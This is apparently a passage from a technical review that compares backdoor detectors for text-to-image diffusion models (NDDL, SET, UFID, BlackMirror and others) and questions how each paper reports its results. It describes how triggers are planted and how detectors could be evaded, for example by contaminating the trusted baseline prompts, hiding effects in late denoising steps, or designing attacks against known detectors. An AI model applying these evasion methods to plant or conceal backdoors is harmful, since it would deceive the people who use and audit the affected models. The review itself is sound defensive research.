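| Noise prediction only | 58.7% |
| Latent array only | 59.5% |
| Attention only | 63.5% |
| Latent array and noise prediction | 73.6% |
| Attention and noise prediction | 84.5% |
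| Attention and latent array | 89.8% |
| All three | 99.0% |

No signal alone is much better than guessing. A majority vote of three detectors with these accuracies and independent errors would be right only about 66% of the time. The jump to 99% suggests that much of the evidence is in how the signals change together. A predictor given all three may be able to learn, for example, which changes in the latent array normally follow a certain pattern of attention. The 63.5% applies only to NDDL's own measurements from a single attention layer, so it doesn't show that attention in general is such a weak signal.

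NDDL comes with a simple theoretical argument. Suppose the predictor's error about a normal step is at most $\eta_t$, and the backdoor adds a disturbance $\delta_t$. The measured error is then at most $\eta_t$ on a benign run and at least $\|\delta_t\|-\eta_t$ on a triggered one, so the two are guaranteed to be separable at that step if $\|\delta_t\|>2\eta_t$. But this requires the predictor's error bound to hold even at the unusual states that a triggered run reaches, although the predictor was trained only on benign runs.

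Like T2IShield, NDDL can look for the trigger in a flagged prompt. It replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning, such as "a" and "of", and checks how far the score falls. It identified every trigger word in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a sentence trigger.

### What sets the threshold

The five detectors differ in the prompts they learn from and in the part of a generation run they examine.

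| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Denoising steps examined |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered | all 50 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | benign and triggered, from five known attacks | the first 5 or 6 |
| NaviT2I | benign only | the first |
| SET | 1,000 benign | the first 5 |
| NDDL | benign only | steps 16 to 30 worked best |

NDDL's results seem to conflict with the others on timing, since it performed worst in the first 15 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger has not had enough effect by then. The difference probably comes from what each detector measures. NaviT2I compares a prompt with a masked copy of itself, so it can detect a word's direct effect immediately, whereas NDDL can detect a trigger only after the run departs from its expected course.

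A defender who suspects an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts to learn from, and examples from other attacks may lead to the wrong threshold, as they did for T2IShield and DAA-S. Benign prompts are easy to collect. SET and NDDL learn only from these, without assumptions about what triggers do, so they can in principle flag previously unseen kinds of backdoor.

However, a defender can use benign prompts to estimate only how often the detector raises false alarms, not how many triggered prompts it would catch. For example, a defender with 999 benign prompts could flag any prompt that scores above the tenth-highest of them. About 1% of new benign prompts from the same source would then cause a false alarm, whatever the distribution of scores. A benign prompt of an unfamiliar kind, such as one in another language, may also produce an unusual response.

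### Learning normal behaviour from a suspect model

SET and NDDL run their trusted prompts through the suspect model itself, so they don't need a benign reference model. Harmless fine-tuning also shouldn't cause many false alarms, because the detector's baseline already includes the fine-tuned model's behavior.

The method assumes that the suspect model responds normally to these trusted, clean prompts, and neither detector verifies this. The detector learns what is normal from the model's responses, so if the model already misbehaves on those prompts, the detector will treat the misbehaviour as the standard for judging other prompts.

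This can happen if the trusted prompts include an everyday trigger such as "beautiful cat". In the invented example, replacing 2 of the 200 benign prompts with triggered ones that score 2.5 would raise the threshold from 0.11 to about 0.81. With 20 triggered prompts, the threshold would reach about 2.5 and the detector would miss the trigger. The effect could be worse in practice, because a predictor trained on triggered runs would also learn to predict them, which would lower their scores. SET leaves out the most distant points when it calculates its centre, which offers some protection if only a few trusted prompts contain the trigger.

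A backdoor can also affect prompts without the trigger. If planting it makes the model's attention or noise predictions more erratic on ordinary prompts, the sphere or the standard deviation will grow, and a triggered prompt will have to deviate more to be flagged. An attacker who knows about the detector might try to cause this. And if a model adds a logo to every picture, as in the silent branding attack described earlier, the detector learns the logo as part of the model's normal behaviour.

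The assumption is reasonable for many published attacks, because attackers try to preserve clean behaviour. It also doesn't require the suspect model to match a benign one, only that triggered prompts produce something different from the suspect's own normal behaviour. Passing SET or NDDL therefore shows only that a prompt affects this particular model similarly to the trusted prompts.

A defender can check part of the assumption by looking at the pictures from the trusted prompts. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts all give acceptable pictures, then by the $3/n$ rule the share of unacceptable ones is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This doesn't establish that the attention maps and noise predictions behind those pictures are normal, and the defender would again need a benign reference to check them.

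## What can be detected from prompts and images alone?

A customer who rents a text-to-image model through an online service can't read its attention maps or activations, and has only the prompt and the returned image. A working backdoor should still leave some evidence in that pair, because the image doesn't match the prompt.

### Does the picture fit the prompt?

The obvious test is to compute the CLIP score of each image against its prompt and flag low scores. Li and colleagues, who designed the black-box detector BlackMirror, first tried this as a baseline. These are their average scores, multiplied by 100.

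| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | fixed image | 29.20 | 19.79 |
| Personalisation | dog becomes cat | 31.58 | 21.29 |
| Rickrolling | dog becomes cat | 31.83 | 25.06 |
| EvilEdit | dog becomes cat | 31.67 | 27.68 |
| Rickrolling | black-and-white style | 31.99 | 29.17 |
| BadT2I | dog becomes cat | 32.06 | 30.46 |
| BadT2I | black-and-white style | 32.06 | 31.90 |
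| BadT2I | patch | 32.06 | 32.03 |

The fixed image lowers the score by more than 9 points, while BadT2I's patch lowers it by 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the score separates the two groups only when the backdoor replaces the entire picture, and that it fails in most cases where the trigger changes one object, patch or style. The personalisation attack doesn't fit this pattern well, because it is meant to replace only the dog but lowers the score by more than 10 points. Perhaps the new word also pushes out the rest of the scene.

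The CLIP score is a weak test because it gives one number for the whole picture. If a prompt asks for a fluffy dog jumping in the snow and the model draws a fluffy cat doing the same, most of the description still fits. The CLIP score's average F1 score across the eight attacks was 65.6%, about the same as flagging every prompt when half contain triggers. Scoring separate regions of the picture raised this only to 71.1%.

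### UFID and pictures that are too alike

A defender can also change the prompt slightly and check whether the picture changes. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) justifies this with a causal argument. In a clean model, the input determines the picture, so a different input gives a different picture. In a backdoored model, the attacker both adds the trigger to the input and decides what the trigger will produce. This creates a second causal path to the picture that bypasses the rest of the input, so changing the rest should make little difference as long as the trigger survives.

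For models without prompts, UFID adds a little random noise to the starting noise. For text-to-image models, it appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt. By default it makes four variants, generates a picture from each of them and from the original prompt, and converts the pictures into vectors with an image encoder. It then computes the cosine similarity $S_c$ of every pair and combines them into a score called the graph density:

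$$\frac{\sum_{m<n}S_c(y_m,y_n)}{|\mathbb M|(|\mathbb M|-1)},$$

where $y_m$ and $y_n$ are the vectors of two pictures and $|\mathbb M|$ is the number of variants. The score is proportional to the average similarity, and UFID flags a prompt if it is above a threshold.

Guan and colleagues also offer a theorem, but its assumption contains most of its conclusion. The assumption is that $\sigma_c\ge\sigma_b+\rho^2$, where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ measure how much clean and backdoored pictures vary, and $\rho^2$ is the variance of the perturbed starting noise. According to an earlier lemma, the perturbation divides the variation in the pictures by $\rho^2$. If this applies to both groups, dividing the assumption by $\rho^2$ gives the theorem's conclusion, that the two groups' variation still differs by at least 1. Experiments are needed to show whether real triggers reduce variety enough to meet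 the assumption.

In Guan and colleagues' own tests, UFID's AUROC was 96% to 100% on noise triggers. For text triggers on Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on pictures of faces or Pokémon, it was 94% to 96% against VillanDiffusion, 87% to 91% against Rickrolling and 81% to 82% against personalisation. The AUROC depended heavily on the encoder. Against VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon pictures, it was 64% and 68% with two encoders trained to classify photographs, and 90% to 97% with four versions of CLIP.

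The way UFID sets its threshold may not suit more varied prompts. It generates pictures from 20 clean prompts, averages each picture's similarity to the others, and uses the highest average as the threshold. These pictures come from different prompts, but the score for a new prompt compares pictures made from variants of that one prompt. When every clean prompt describes a face, pictures from different prompts look alike, which raises the threshold. If the 20 prompts covered unrelated subjects, such as castles and sandwiches, the threshold would probably be lower, and the similarity among five benign pictures of a dog on a beach might exceed it.

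UFID, like Elijah's uniformity score, can miss backdoors that leave most of the picture free to vary. Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.94 for VillanDiffusion's triggered pictures and 0.82 for benign ones. The gap was much smaller for BadT2I, where benign pictures averaged 0.748 and triggered ones averaged 0.757 for the object backdoor, 0.767 for the patch backdoor and 0.764 for the style backdoor.

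Guan and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest subtracting the CLIP score from the graph density. With this change, they report an AUROC of 90% for BadT2I's patch, 94% for its object and 86% for its style, using 100 prompts for each. These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that neither measure differs much between benign and triggered prompts for this attack, because combining two weak signals rarely improves detection by so much.

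UFID also tests an attacker who tries to evade detection by mixing clean pictures in with the target during training. Detection got worse, but the backdoor stopped reproducing its target reliably. This test used a fixed target image, however, and BadT2I shows that an attacker who only wants to change one object can produce varied pictures without giving up the target.

Changing a prompt can also switch off the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a model backdoored to draw a Chow Chow for "beautiful car" draws a car when that prompt is altered. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that EvilEdit works in short prompts but fails in long ones. If an appended phrase disables the trigger, the pictures will vary normally and UFID will pass the prompt.

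### BlackMirror and the objects in the picture

BlackMirror, which Li and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, compares the prompt and the picture one object at a time. It then checks whether any mismatch persists when the prompt changes. It needs no training, but it uses two other models: a language model to read the prompt and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. For object backdoors, it works as follows:

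1. The language model lists the objects that the prompt mentions.
2. The vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists.
3. The language model matches the two lists, treating synonyms as the same object. Objects on both lists are "safe". Those only in the picture are "new", and those only in the prompt are "lost".
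4. BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt and generates five more pictures. The safe objects came out correctly, so they are unlikely to be part of the trigger.
5. For each new or lost object, the vision-language model answers whether each of the five pictures contains it. BlackMirror converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a probability $s^{(i)}$.

The stability score of a new object $o$ is its average probability of being present, and that of a lost object is its average probability of being absent:

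$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}s^{(i)}(o),\qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o)=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-s^{(i)}(o)\big).$$

BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest of these scores exceeds 0.999.

One of Li and colleagues' test prompts is "A cute dog jumps up to catch a frisbee", where "cute dog" is an EvilEdit trigger for a cat. Suppose the picture shows a cat, a frisbee and some grass. The frisbee is safe, the cat and the grass are new, and the dog is lost. BlackMirror removes the frisbee from some of the variants and generates five pictures. With invented probabilities, the check might give these results:

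| Deviation | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Dog absent | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Grass present | 0.9990 | 0.9950 | 0.0300 | 0.9980 | 0.0100 | 0.6064 |

BlackMirror flags the prompt because the cat and the missing dog both exceed the threshold. The grass doesn't exceed it, because two of the new pictures have no grass.

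Five pictures can average more than 0.999 only if each scores above 0.995, so the method suits backdoors that work nearly every time. If a trigger produced its target in 61% of pictures, the rate for EvilEdit in Lin and colleagues' tests as judged by GPT-4o, all five pictures would show the target only about 8% of the time. Masking could also disable a trigger that consists of a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. If the garden comes out correctly, BlackMirror may remove it from the prompt, which would remove part of the trigger.

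BlackMirror checks for patches and styles in parallel, using the same new pictures. For patches, it uses the vision-language model to detect any region that looks pasted in or out of place. For styles, it uses the model to select a style from a fixed list, then checks whether the prompt requested that style and whether the style recurs. BlackMirror has no separate check for fixed images and detects them through their mismatched objects.

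### BlackMirror's results and cost

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Recall is the share of working triggers that BlackMirror flagged.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | dog becomes cat | 90% | 14% |
| EvilEdit | cat becomes zebra | 86% | 10% |
| Personalisation | dog becomes cat | 96% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | dog becomes cat | 100% | 4% |
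| VillanDiffusion | fixed image | 100% | 28% |
| BadT2I | patch | 96% | 16% |
| Rickrolling | black-and-white style | 100% | 20% |
| BadT2I | black-and-white style | 96% | 28% |

The average recall was 95%, with a 15% false alarm rate and an F1 score of 89.5%, about 17 points above UFID's in the same tests. The paper's text gives false alarm rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit, which contradicts its table.

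The tests also seem smaller than the paper describes. It mentions 200 prompts for each attack, but the reported percentages fit about 50, of which 25 to 32 counted as benign. The personalisation results fit no false alarms in 27 benign prompts, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 11%. Li and colleagues count a triggered prompt as benign if a vision-language model doesn't find the target in the generated image. VillanDiffusion's figures fit nine false alarms among 32 prompts counted as benign. If half of the 50 prompts contained the trigger, seven of those 32 did, and some of the nine false alarms may have been correct detections.

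In a second round with different targets, the average F1 score was 88.5%, but recall fell to 52% when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes. The object-matching instructions may be responsible, since they tell the language model to treat two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other. "Bike" can mean a motorbike, so the language model could remove the mismatch before BlackMirror checks whether it is stable.

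Detection is also sensitive to the threshold. For BadT2I's dogs and cats, a threshold of 0.5 gave 100% recall and 50% false alarms. Raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 cut recall from 90% to 50% without reducing false alarms. The results at 0.999 match those in the main comparison, so Li and colleagues may have chosen the threshold using their test prompts. A defender using another vision-language model would probably need a different threshold.

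BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per check on two graphics cards, compared with 24 for UFID, and spends most of that time generating pictures. Each check needs five new pictures, so a customer who pays per picture would pay for six instead of one. BlackMirror finds an average of about three suspicious deviations per prompt, and the vision-language model has to check all five new pictures for each deviation. Using only one new picture saves time but leads to more mistakes. The false alarm rate for VillanDiffusion was 56% with one new picture, twice the rate with five.

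### Adding the provider's noise logs

Temporal noise consistency, the method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, takes much less computation but can't run on prompts and images alone. It needs the denoiser's noise prediction at each monitored step for every prompt under test, plus the same records for 500 clean prompts, which the provider supplies. It doesn't need the weights, the trigger or a benign reference model. *Backdoor Sentinel* calls this "gray-box" access and assumes an auditor, such as a government agency, whose contract with the provider covers the records. An ordinary customer doesn't receive them, although anyone who downloads the model can log the same predictions.

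The detector measures how much the noise prediction changes between neighbouring steps:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and $\hat\epsilon_t(c)$ is the prediction at step $t$ for prompt $c$. Clean prompts give a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step. The detector flags a prompt if the change exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step. In a 50-step run, it monitors roughly the first 30.

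The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 3 would give more false alarms, because each step is another chance to cross the limit. Even if the changes were independent and normally distributed, about 4% of clean prompts would cross it at least once in 31 steps.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the method was 93.8% accurate against BadT2I with a one-character trigger, 91.2% with a sentence trigger, and 96.2% against VillanDiffusion. It was less accurate against EvilEdit (74.4%) and DreamBooth personalisation (74.9%). The EvilEdit figure may be too high, because the triggered prompts all contained "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs" while the clean prompts contained no dogs, so the detector may have responded partly to the dogs.

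The clean records must also match the provider's settings. Detection was much worse when the baseline and the test used different guidance factors, which control how much the model exaggerates the prompt's influence. An auditor therefore needs a baseline for each factor that users can choose. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise in the same way, so the researchers measured changes in the latent array instead. Detection accuracy on that model was 76.7% and 85.4% for the two BadT2I triggers.

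An attacker might try to hide the backdoor in the later steps, which the detector doesn't monitor. When the researchers trained BadT2I only on those steps, the backdoor never worked. But both versions of the attack were designed to add a patch to the image. The last steps of generation settle fine detail, so a backdoor that changes only texture might still work there.

The audit also depends on the provider's honesty. In this scenario, the provider deployed a bad model without knowing it, but a provider who wanted to hide a backdoor could send logs from a different model.

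### Stable bias or backdoor?

Benign models also add and omit objects. When Li and colleagues turned off BlackMirror's stability check, it flagged an average of 93% of benign prompts, because almost every picture contained something that wasn't in the prompt or lacked something that was. The stability check reduced this to 15%. It relies on the assumption that a backdoor's effect persists while harmless deviations do not.

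Some harmless deviations persist too. A model trained on photographs of dogs catching frisbees may put grass in nearly every picture, and BlackMirror would flag a benign prompt because of the grass. It could also flag a benign prompt because the model regularly leaves an object out of crowded scenes. Generating more pictures would make a stable bias look more certain.

A false alarm rate of 15% is high for a service with few attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one. The other models in the system add errors too, because an object that the vision-language model regularly misses looks the same as one that the image model never draws.

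A second text-to-image model could help identify harmless biases. If it also draws grass for the same prompt, the grass is probably an ordinary association, whereas a cat in place of the dog would remain suspicious. Any service the customer can access would do, though its biases might differ. A defender could also remove the suspect words one at a time. Deleting "cute" shouldn't turn a cat back into a dog, so if it does, the word has an effect that its meaning can't explain. Each test requires more images, and neither is part of BlackMirror.

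Generated images alone can't show why a model behaves as it does. If "beautiful cat" reliably produces a zebra, an attacker may have planted the link, or someone may have accidentally mislabelled the training images. A user would want to know about the fault either way, but someone investigating an attack would need evidence beyond the images.

BlackMirror also depends on knowing the kinds of attack in advance. Its style check chooses from six styles: oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. These include all three styles in Li and colleagues' tests. A backdoor that made every picture look like a Japanese woodblock print might be classed as "none" and pass. None of the three checks looks at colours, numbers or positions. If a trigger turned red cars blue, the prompt and the picture would both contain a car, so BlackMirror would probably miss the change.

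## How reliable are the detectors outside their own papers?

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from the people who designed the detectors. Other teams have since tested several of the same detectors, usually to compare them with a new one of their own. The BlackMirror, SET and NDDL papers each include such a comparison. All three are by "Li and colleagues", but these are three separate teams. Lin and colleagues, who had no detector of their own to promote, also tested defences for their BackdoorDM benchmark.

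### T2IShield in other hands

T2IShield's designers reported average F1 scores of 86.5% and 88.9% for its two tests. The BlackMirror paper gives it an average precision of 53.42%, while the NDDL paper gives it accuracies from 73.3% to 85.5%. Nobody can tell from these figures alone how far the papers disagree, because precision, accuracy and F1 measure different things. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the share of benign prompts that cause a false alarm, and $\pi$ the share of test prompts that contain a trigger, then

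$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-f),\qquad F_1=\frac{2\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f+\pi}.$$

Three invented detectors show how far apart the measures can be on an even mix of benign and triggered prompts.

| What the detector flags | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10% of triggered prompts, no benign ones | 100% | 55% | 18.2% |
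| 90% of triggered prompts, 30% of benign ones | 75% | 80% | 81.8% |

The BlackMirror paper also gives recall and false alarm rates. On average, T2IShield flagged 43.2% of triggered prompts and 45.3% of benign ones, so its accuracy on an even mix would be about 49%, no better than chance. The next table gives accuracy on this scale from all three papers for the attacks they share. The SET paper scores T2IShield's Frobenius and covariance tests separately, and the table lists them in that order.

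| Detector | Attack | BlackMirror paper | SET paper | NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 52.4% | 64.4%, 97.0% | 84.8% |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 34.8% | 42.4%, 49.7% | 85.3% |
| T2IShield | Rickrolling | 56.2% | 85.7%, 98.4% | 85.5% |
| NaviT2I | BadT2I | 88.0% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 72.0% | 61.2% | 94.8% |
| NaviT2I | Rickrolling | 92.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
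| UFID | BadT2I | 62.0% | 50.1% | 71.5% |
| UFID | EvilEdit | 64.4% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| UFID | Rickrolling | 70.0% | 50.1% | 62.0% |

The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement about T2IShield, and the mix of prompts explains a little more. The BlackMirror paper describes an even split between triggered and benign prompts, but for four of its eight attacks, T2IShield's percentages fit 35 triggered prompts and 15 benign ones. For BadT2I, they fit a detector that flagged 11 of the triggered prompts and 4 of the benign ones, which gives the published precision of 73.3%. On an even mix, the same detector would have a precision of 54.1%. Correcting all eight attacks this way lowers the average precision from 53.4% to about 45%. The estimates are also rough because the samples are so small. On Rickrolling, 8 false alarms among 15 benign prompts are consistent with a true false-alarm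 rate anywhere from 27% to 79%.

A detection threshold that suits one source of prompts might cause many false alarms on another. The T2IShield paper sets its thresholds on prompts from DiffusionDB, and the NDDL paper also uses DiffusionDB. The SET paper uses MS-COCO captions, and the BlackMirror paper uses prompts that a language model wrote in the style of photo captions. DiffusionDB prompts are often much longer than captions, which could change how much the attention maps differ from one another.

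This can't easily explain EvilEdit, though. To reach 85.3% accuracy on an even mix, a detector has to catch at least 70.6% of the triggered prompts, even if it raises no false alarms. The other two papers report that T2IShield performs at or below chance on the same attack. The NDDL paper may have used a modified version of T2IShield. It reports that the detector found every word of a two-word trigger in 81.3% of prompts and every word of a sentence trigger in 73.8%. T2IShield's original search narrows a prompt down to one word, so it couldn't have done this without changes.

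### Which results hold up?

NaviT2I detects Rickrolling and BadT2I consistently across studies. Three teams, using different prompts and two versions of Stable Diffusion, measured accuracies of 88% or more. EvilEdit is again the exception, with accuracies from 61.2% to 94.8%.

As its design would suggest, UFID works well on VillanDiffusion, whose trigger always produces the same picture, but often performs close to chance on attacks that let the picture vary. On VillanDiffusion, the SET paper measured an accuracy of 99.8%, and the BlackMirror paper found no false alarms.

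The SET paper also tested Dynamic Attention Analysis. The detector's stronger version, DAA-S, had an average AUROC of 87.7% in its own paper and 86.0% in the SET paper, but the order of the attacks, from easiest to hardest to detect, was nearly reversed. On BadT2I, the AUROC was 61.3% in the detector's own paper and 97.3% in the SET paper. On the sentence-structure attack, it fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. Someone choosing a detector for a particular attack would reach opposite conclusions from the two papers.

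The papers may calculate AUROC, a threshold-independent measure, in different ways, which would make their results harder to compare. On Rickrolling, the SET and NDDL papers report nearly the same accuracy for NaviT2I (88.2% and 88.0%) but different AUROCs (99.9% and 89.1%). In the NDDL paper's main table, AUROC is within about one point of accuracy for every detector and attack. This would happen if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores, because it would then equal accuracy when the two classes are the same size. AUROC and accuracy aren't exactly equal in the table, so this can't be the whole explanation. If it is roughly right, the paper's AUROCs don't show how much a better threshold would help.

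### What BackdoorDM found

T2IShield relies on the tendency of triggers to make all the words' attention maps look alike. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly in VillanDiffusion's text version, but not in EvilEdit, where each word kept a distinct map. They suggest this is because replacing a single object has little influence on the rest of the prompt. Their finding supports the low EvilEdit scores in the SET and BlackMirror papers and makes the 85.3% in the NDDL paper harder to accept. In the EvilEdit maps, the word "dog" was linked to a region showing a cat, and a detector could look for such mismatches.

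Lin and colleagues tested detection directly once, by giving TERD starting noise with and without triggers. TERD classified every input correctly for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which confirms its designers' claim for these attacks. But the triggers, a grey box or a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the noise, were easy to see.

Their other tests measured whether a defence stops the backdoor from working. For Elijah, which tries to remove the backdoor after finding a trigger, they compared the image the model generates when the trigger is present with the attacker's target image. A larger error between the two means a weaker backdoor.

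| Attack | Error before Elijah | Error after Elijah | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | +11.65 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | −39.26 |

Elijah disrupted the BadDiffusion attack most. It had no measurable effect on the InviBackdoor attack, whose noise trigger is designed to be hard to see, but its repair greatly improved the quality of the backdoored model's clean images.

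T2IShield's repair reduced the attack success rate to exactly zero for all five object-replacement attacks, but it also reduced the share of correct details in images from clean prompts to exactly zero. Even a badly damaged model should get an occasional object right. Blank images or a fault in the evaluation could explain the zeros, and Lin and colleagues don't discuss them, so these figures are poor evidence for or against T2IShield. On VillanDiffusion, where the results look more normal, the repair raised the error by 0.16 but also raised FID from 28.8 to 64.6.

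The benchmark also tested replacing words in the prompt with synonyms, a defence from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*. This lowered the success rate of the new-word personalisation attack from 88.7% to 40.0%, and of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. But the success rate of Rickrolling rose from 96.8% to 100%, and of BadT2I from 40.3% to 83.3%. The last two attacks use unusual characters as triggers, which have no synonyms, so it makes sense that the defence didn't remove them. It is unclear why BadT2I's success rate doubled.

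### Newer attacks and newer models

The NDDL paper tests detectors on STEBA, the fast attack that Pan and colleagues introduced alongside their detector STEDF, and on newer image models called diffusion transformers. These models replace the older U-Net denoiser with the type of network used in language models. The first two columns below give accuracy on STEBA, and the last two give accuracy on diffusion transformers.

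| Detector | STEBA, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | STEBA, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 52.7% | 52.8% | 42.2% | 52.5% |
| T2IShield | 73.3% | 75.8% | not tested | not tested |
| NaviT2I | 79.8% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| STEDF | 89.3% | 83.3% | not tested | not tested |
| NDDL | 96.8% | 97.2% | 91.2% | 92.3% |

On v1.5, all five detectors had their lowest accuracy on STEBA, even STEDF, which comes from the same team as the attack. NDDL has its clearest advantage on this attack because its accuracy was only 1.4 points below its next-lowest result, compared with about 7 to 9 points for the others. On the other four attacks, NDDL and STEDF are within two points of each other, and STEDF is slightly ahead on BadT2I.

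The Stable Diffusion 3.5 test used only the Rickrolling attack. NDDL's accuracy on that attack fell from 98.2% on v1.5 to 91.2%, so its error rate was almost five times as high. NaviT2I lost about four points. UFID scored 42.2%, well below chance, so the triggered pictures were probably less alike than the benign ones, the opposite of what UFID assumes. Changing the sampler on v1.5 had a much smaller effect. NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I stayed between 97.7% and 99.0% with four samplers.

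A backdoor may also work less well on a newer model. Lin and colleagues found that BadT2I turned dogs into cats 40.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 but only 8.3% on version 2.0. If a trigger rarely produces its target, a detector that passes the prompt may be right, because the model may have behaved normally on that run. The NDDL paper reports how often the detectors were right but not how often the triggers worked, so we can't tell whether the detectors or the backdoors weakened.

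### Triggers without a trigger word

The SET paper tested seven detectors on Zhang and colleagues' sentence-structure attack, in which the trigger is a grammatical pattern instead of a particular word.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius test | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| DAA-I | 72.1% | 46.8% |
| DAA-S | 78.3% | 48.6% |
| NaviT2I | 54.9% | 52.1% |
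| UFID | 13.7% | 50.0% |
| SET | 92.9% | 64.9% |

At the thresholds used, six of the seven detectors were at best barely better than guessing. On an even mix of triggered and benign prompts, the covariance test's accuracy of 49.2% means it flagged benign prompts slightly more often than triggered ones. SET's 64.9% means it flagged triggered prompts about 30 percentage points more often than benign ones.

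The covariance test's AUROC of 5.5% means that triggered prompts nearly always scored as less suspicious than benign ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 94.5%, but on Rickrolling the unreversed score reached 99.9%, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know whether to reverse the score.

The same four researchers designed this attack and T2IShield, so they know that detector well. According to the SET paper, the attack tries to leave few abnormal traces in the model's internal responses. Of the attacks in these comparisons, it comes closest to one designed with existing detectors in mind. The SET paper's introduction mentions "adaptive settings", but its main results cover only existing attacks, none of which targets SET. A detector's high score on attacks that predate it is weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who has read its paper.

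None of the four papers includes a trigger based on meaning in its main comparison. The closest evidence is the sentence-structure results, because in both kinds of attack several words activate the backdoor together. BlackMirror doesn't need to identify what activated the backdoor, so it might do better than the detectors in the table unless it removes part of the trigger from the prompt.

### What an even mix leaves out

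For each attack, the NDDL paper uses 1,000 benign and 1,000 triggered prompts. That sample is large enough to distinguish NDDL from STEDF on STEBA, where they differ by 7.5 points. On EvilEdit, NDDL leads by 98.5% to 98.0%, a difference of 10 prompts out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. The table also gives only one result for each attack, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone planted the same backdoor again with a different random seed.

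Papers also differ in how they treat prompts whose trigger fails to produce the target. BlackMirror counts them as benign, while Dynamic Attention Analysis excludes them. A detector that flags every prompt with a trigger, whether or not the trigger works, would therefore get extra false alarms in the first test but not in the second.

A test can be too easy if its clean prompts differ from the triggered ones in more than the trigger. For EvilEdit, the SET paper put the trigger into 500 captions that mentioned cats and compared them with 500 captions chosen at random. A detector could separate many of these by responding to the mention of cats instead of the trigger. A better test would use the same captions with and without the trigger, as the Dynamic Attention Analysis paper did.

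Accuracy on an even mix of benign and triggered prompts also doesn't determine the false alarm rate. If a detector is wrong on a share $e$ of the prompts, its false alarm rate can be anywhere from 0 to $2e$. NDDL's 96.8% accuracy on STEBA therefore allows a false alarm rate of up to 6.4%. The paper doesn't report this rate, which matters more than accuracy in deployment.

### One trigger in 100,000 prompts

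Suppose a detector catches 98% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. On an even mix, 98% of its alarms would be real. Now suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger. Among 10 million prompts there are 100 triggered ones, and the detector catches 98. It also flags 199,998 of the 9,999,900 clean prompts. The share of real alarms is

$$\frac{98}{98+199{,}998}\approx 0.05\%,$$

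or about one in 2,000.

The average recall and false alarm rates in the BlackMirror paper give a rough idea of how published detectors would perform at the same base rate.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 98% | 2% | about 2,000 |
| NaviT2I | 84.8% | 9.3% | about 11,000 |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | about 16,000 |
| UFID | 79.6% | 48.8% | about 61,000 |
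| T2IShield | 43.2% | 45.3% | about 105,000 |

With T2IShield's figures, a flagged prompt is slightly less likely to contain a trigger than a prompt chosen at random.

The detector in the example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001% for half of its alarms to be real. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes about 300,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. A test with 1,000 clean prompts can't establish a rate below about 0.3%, and at that rate only one alarm in about 300 would be real.

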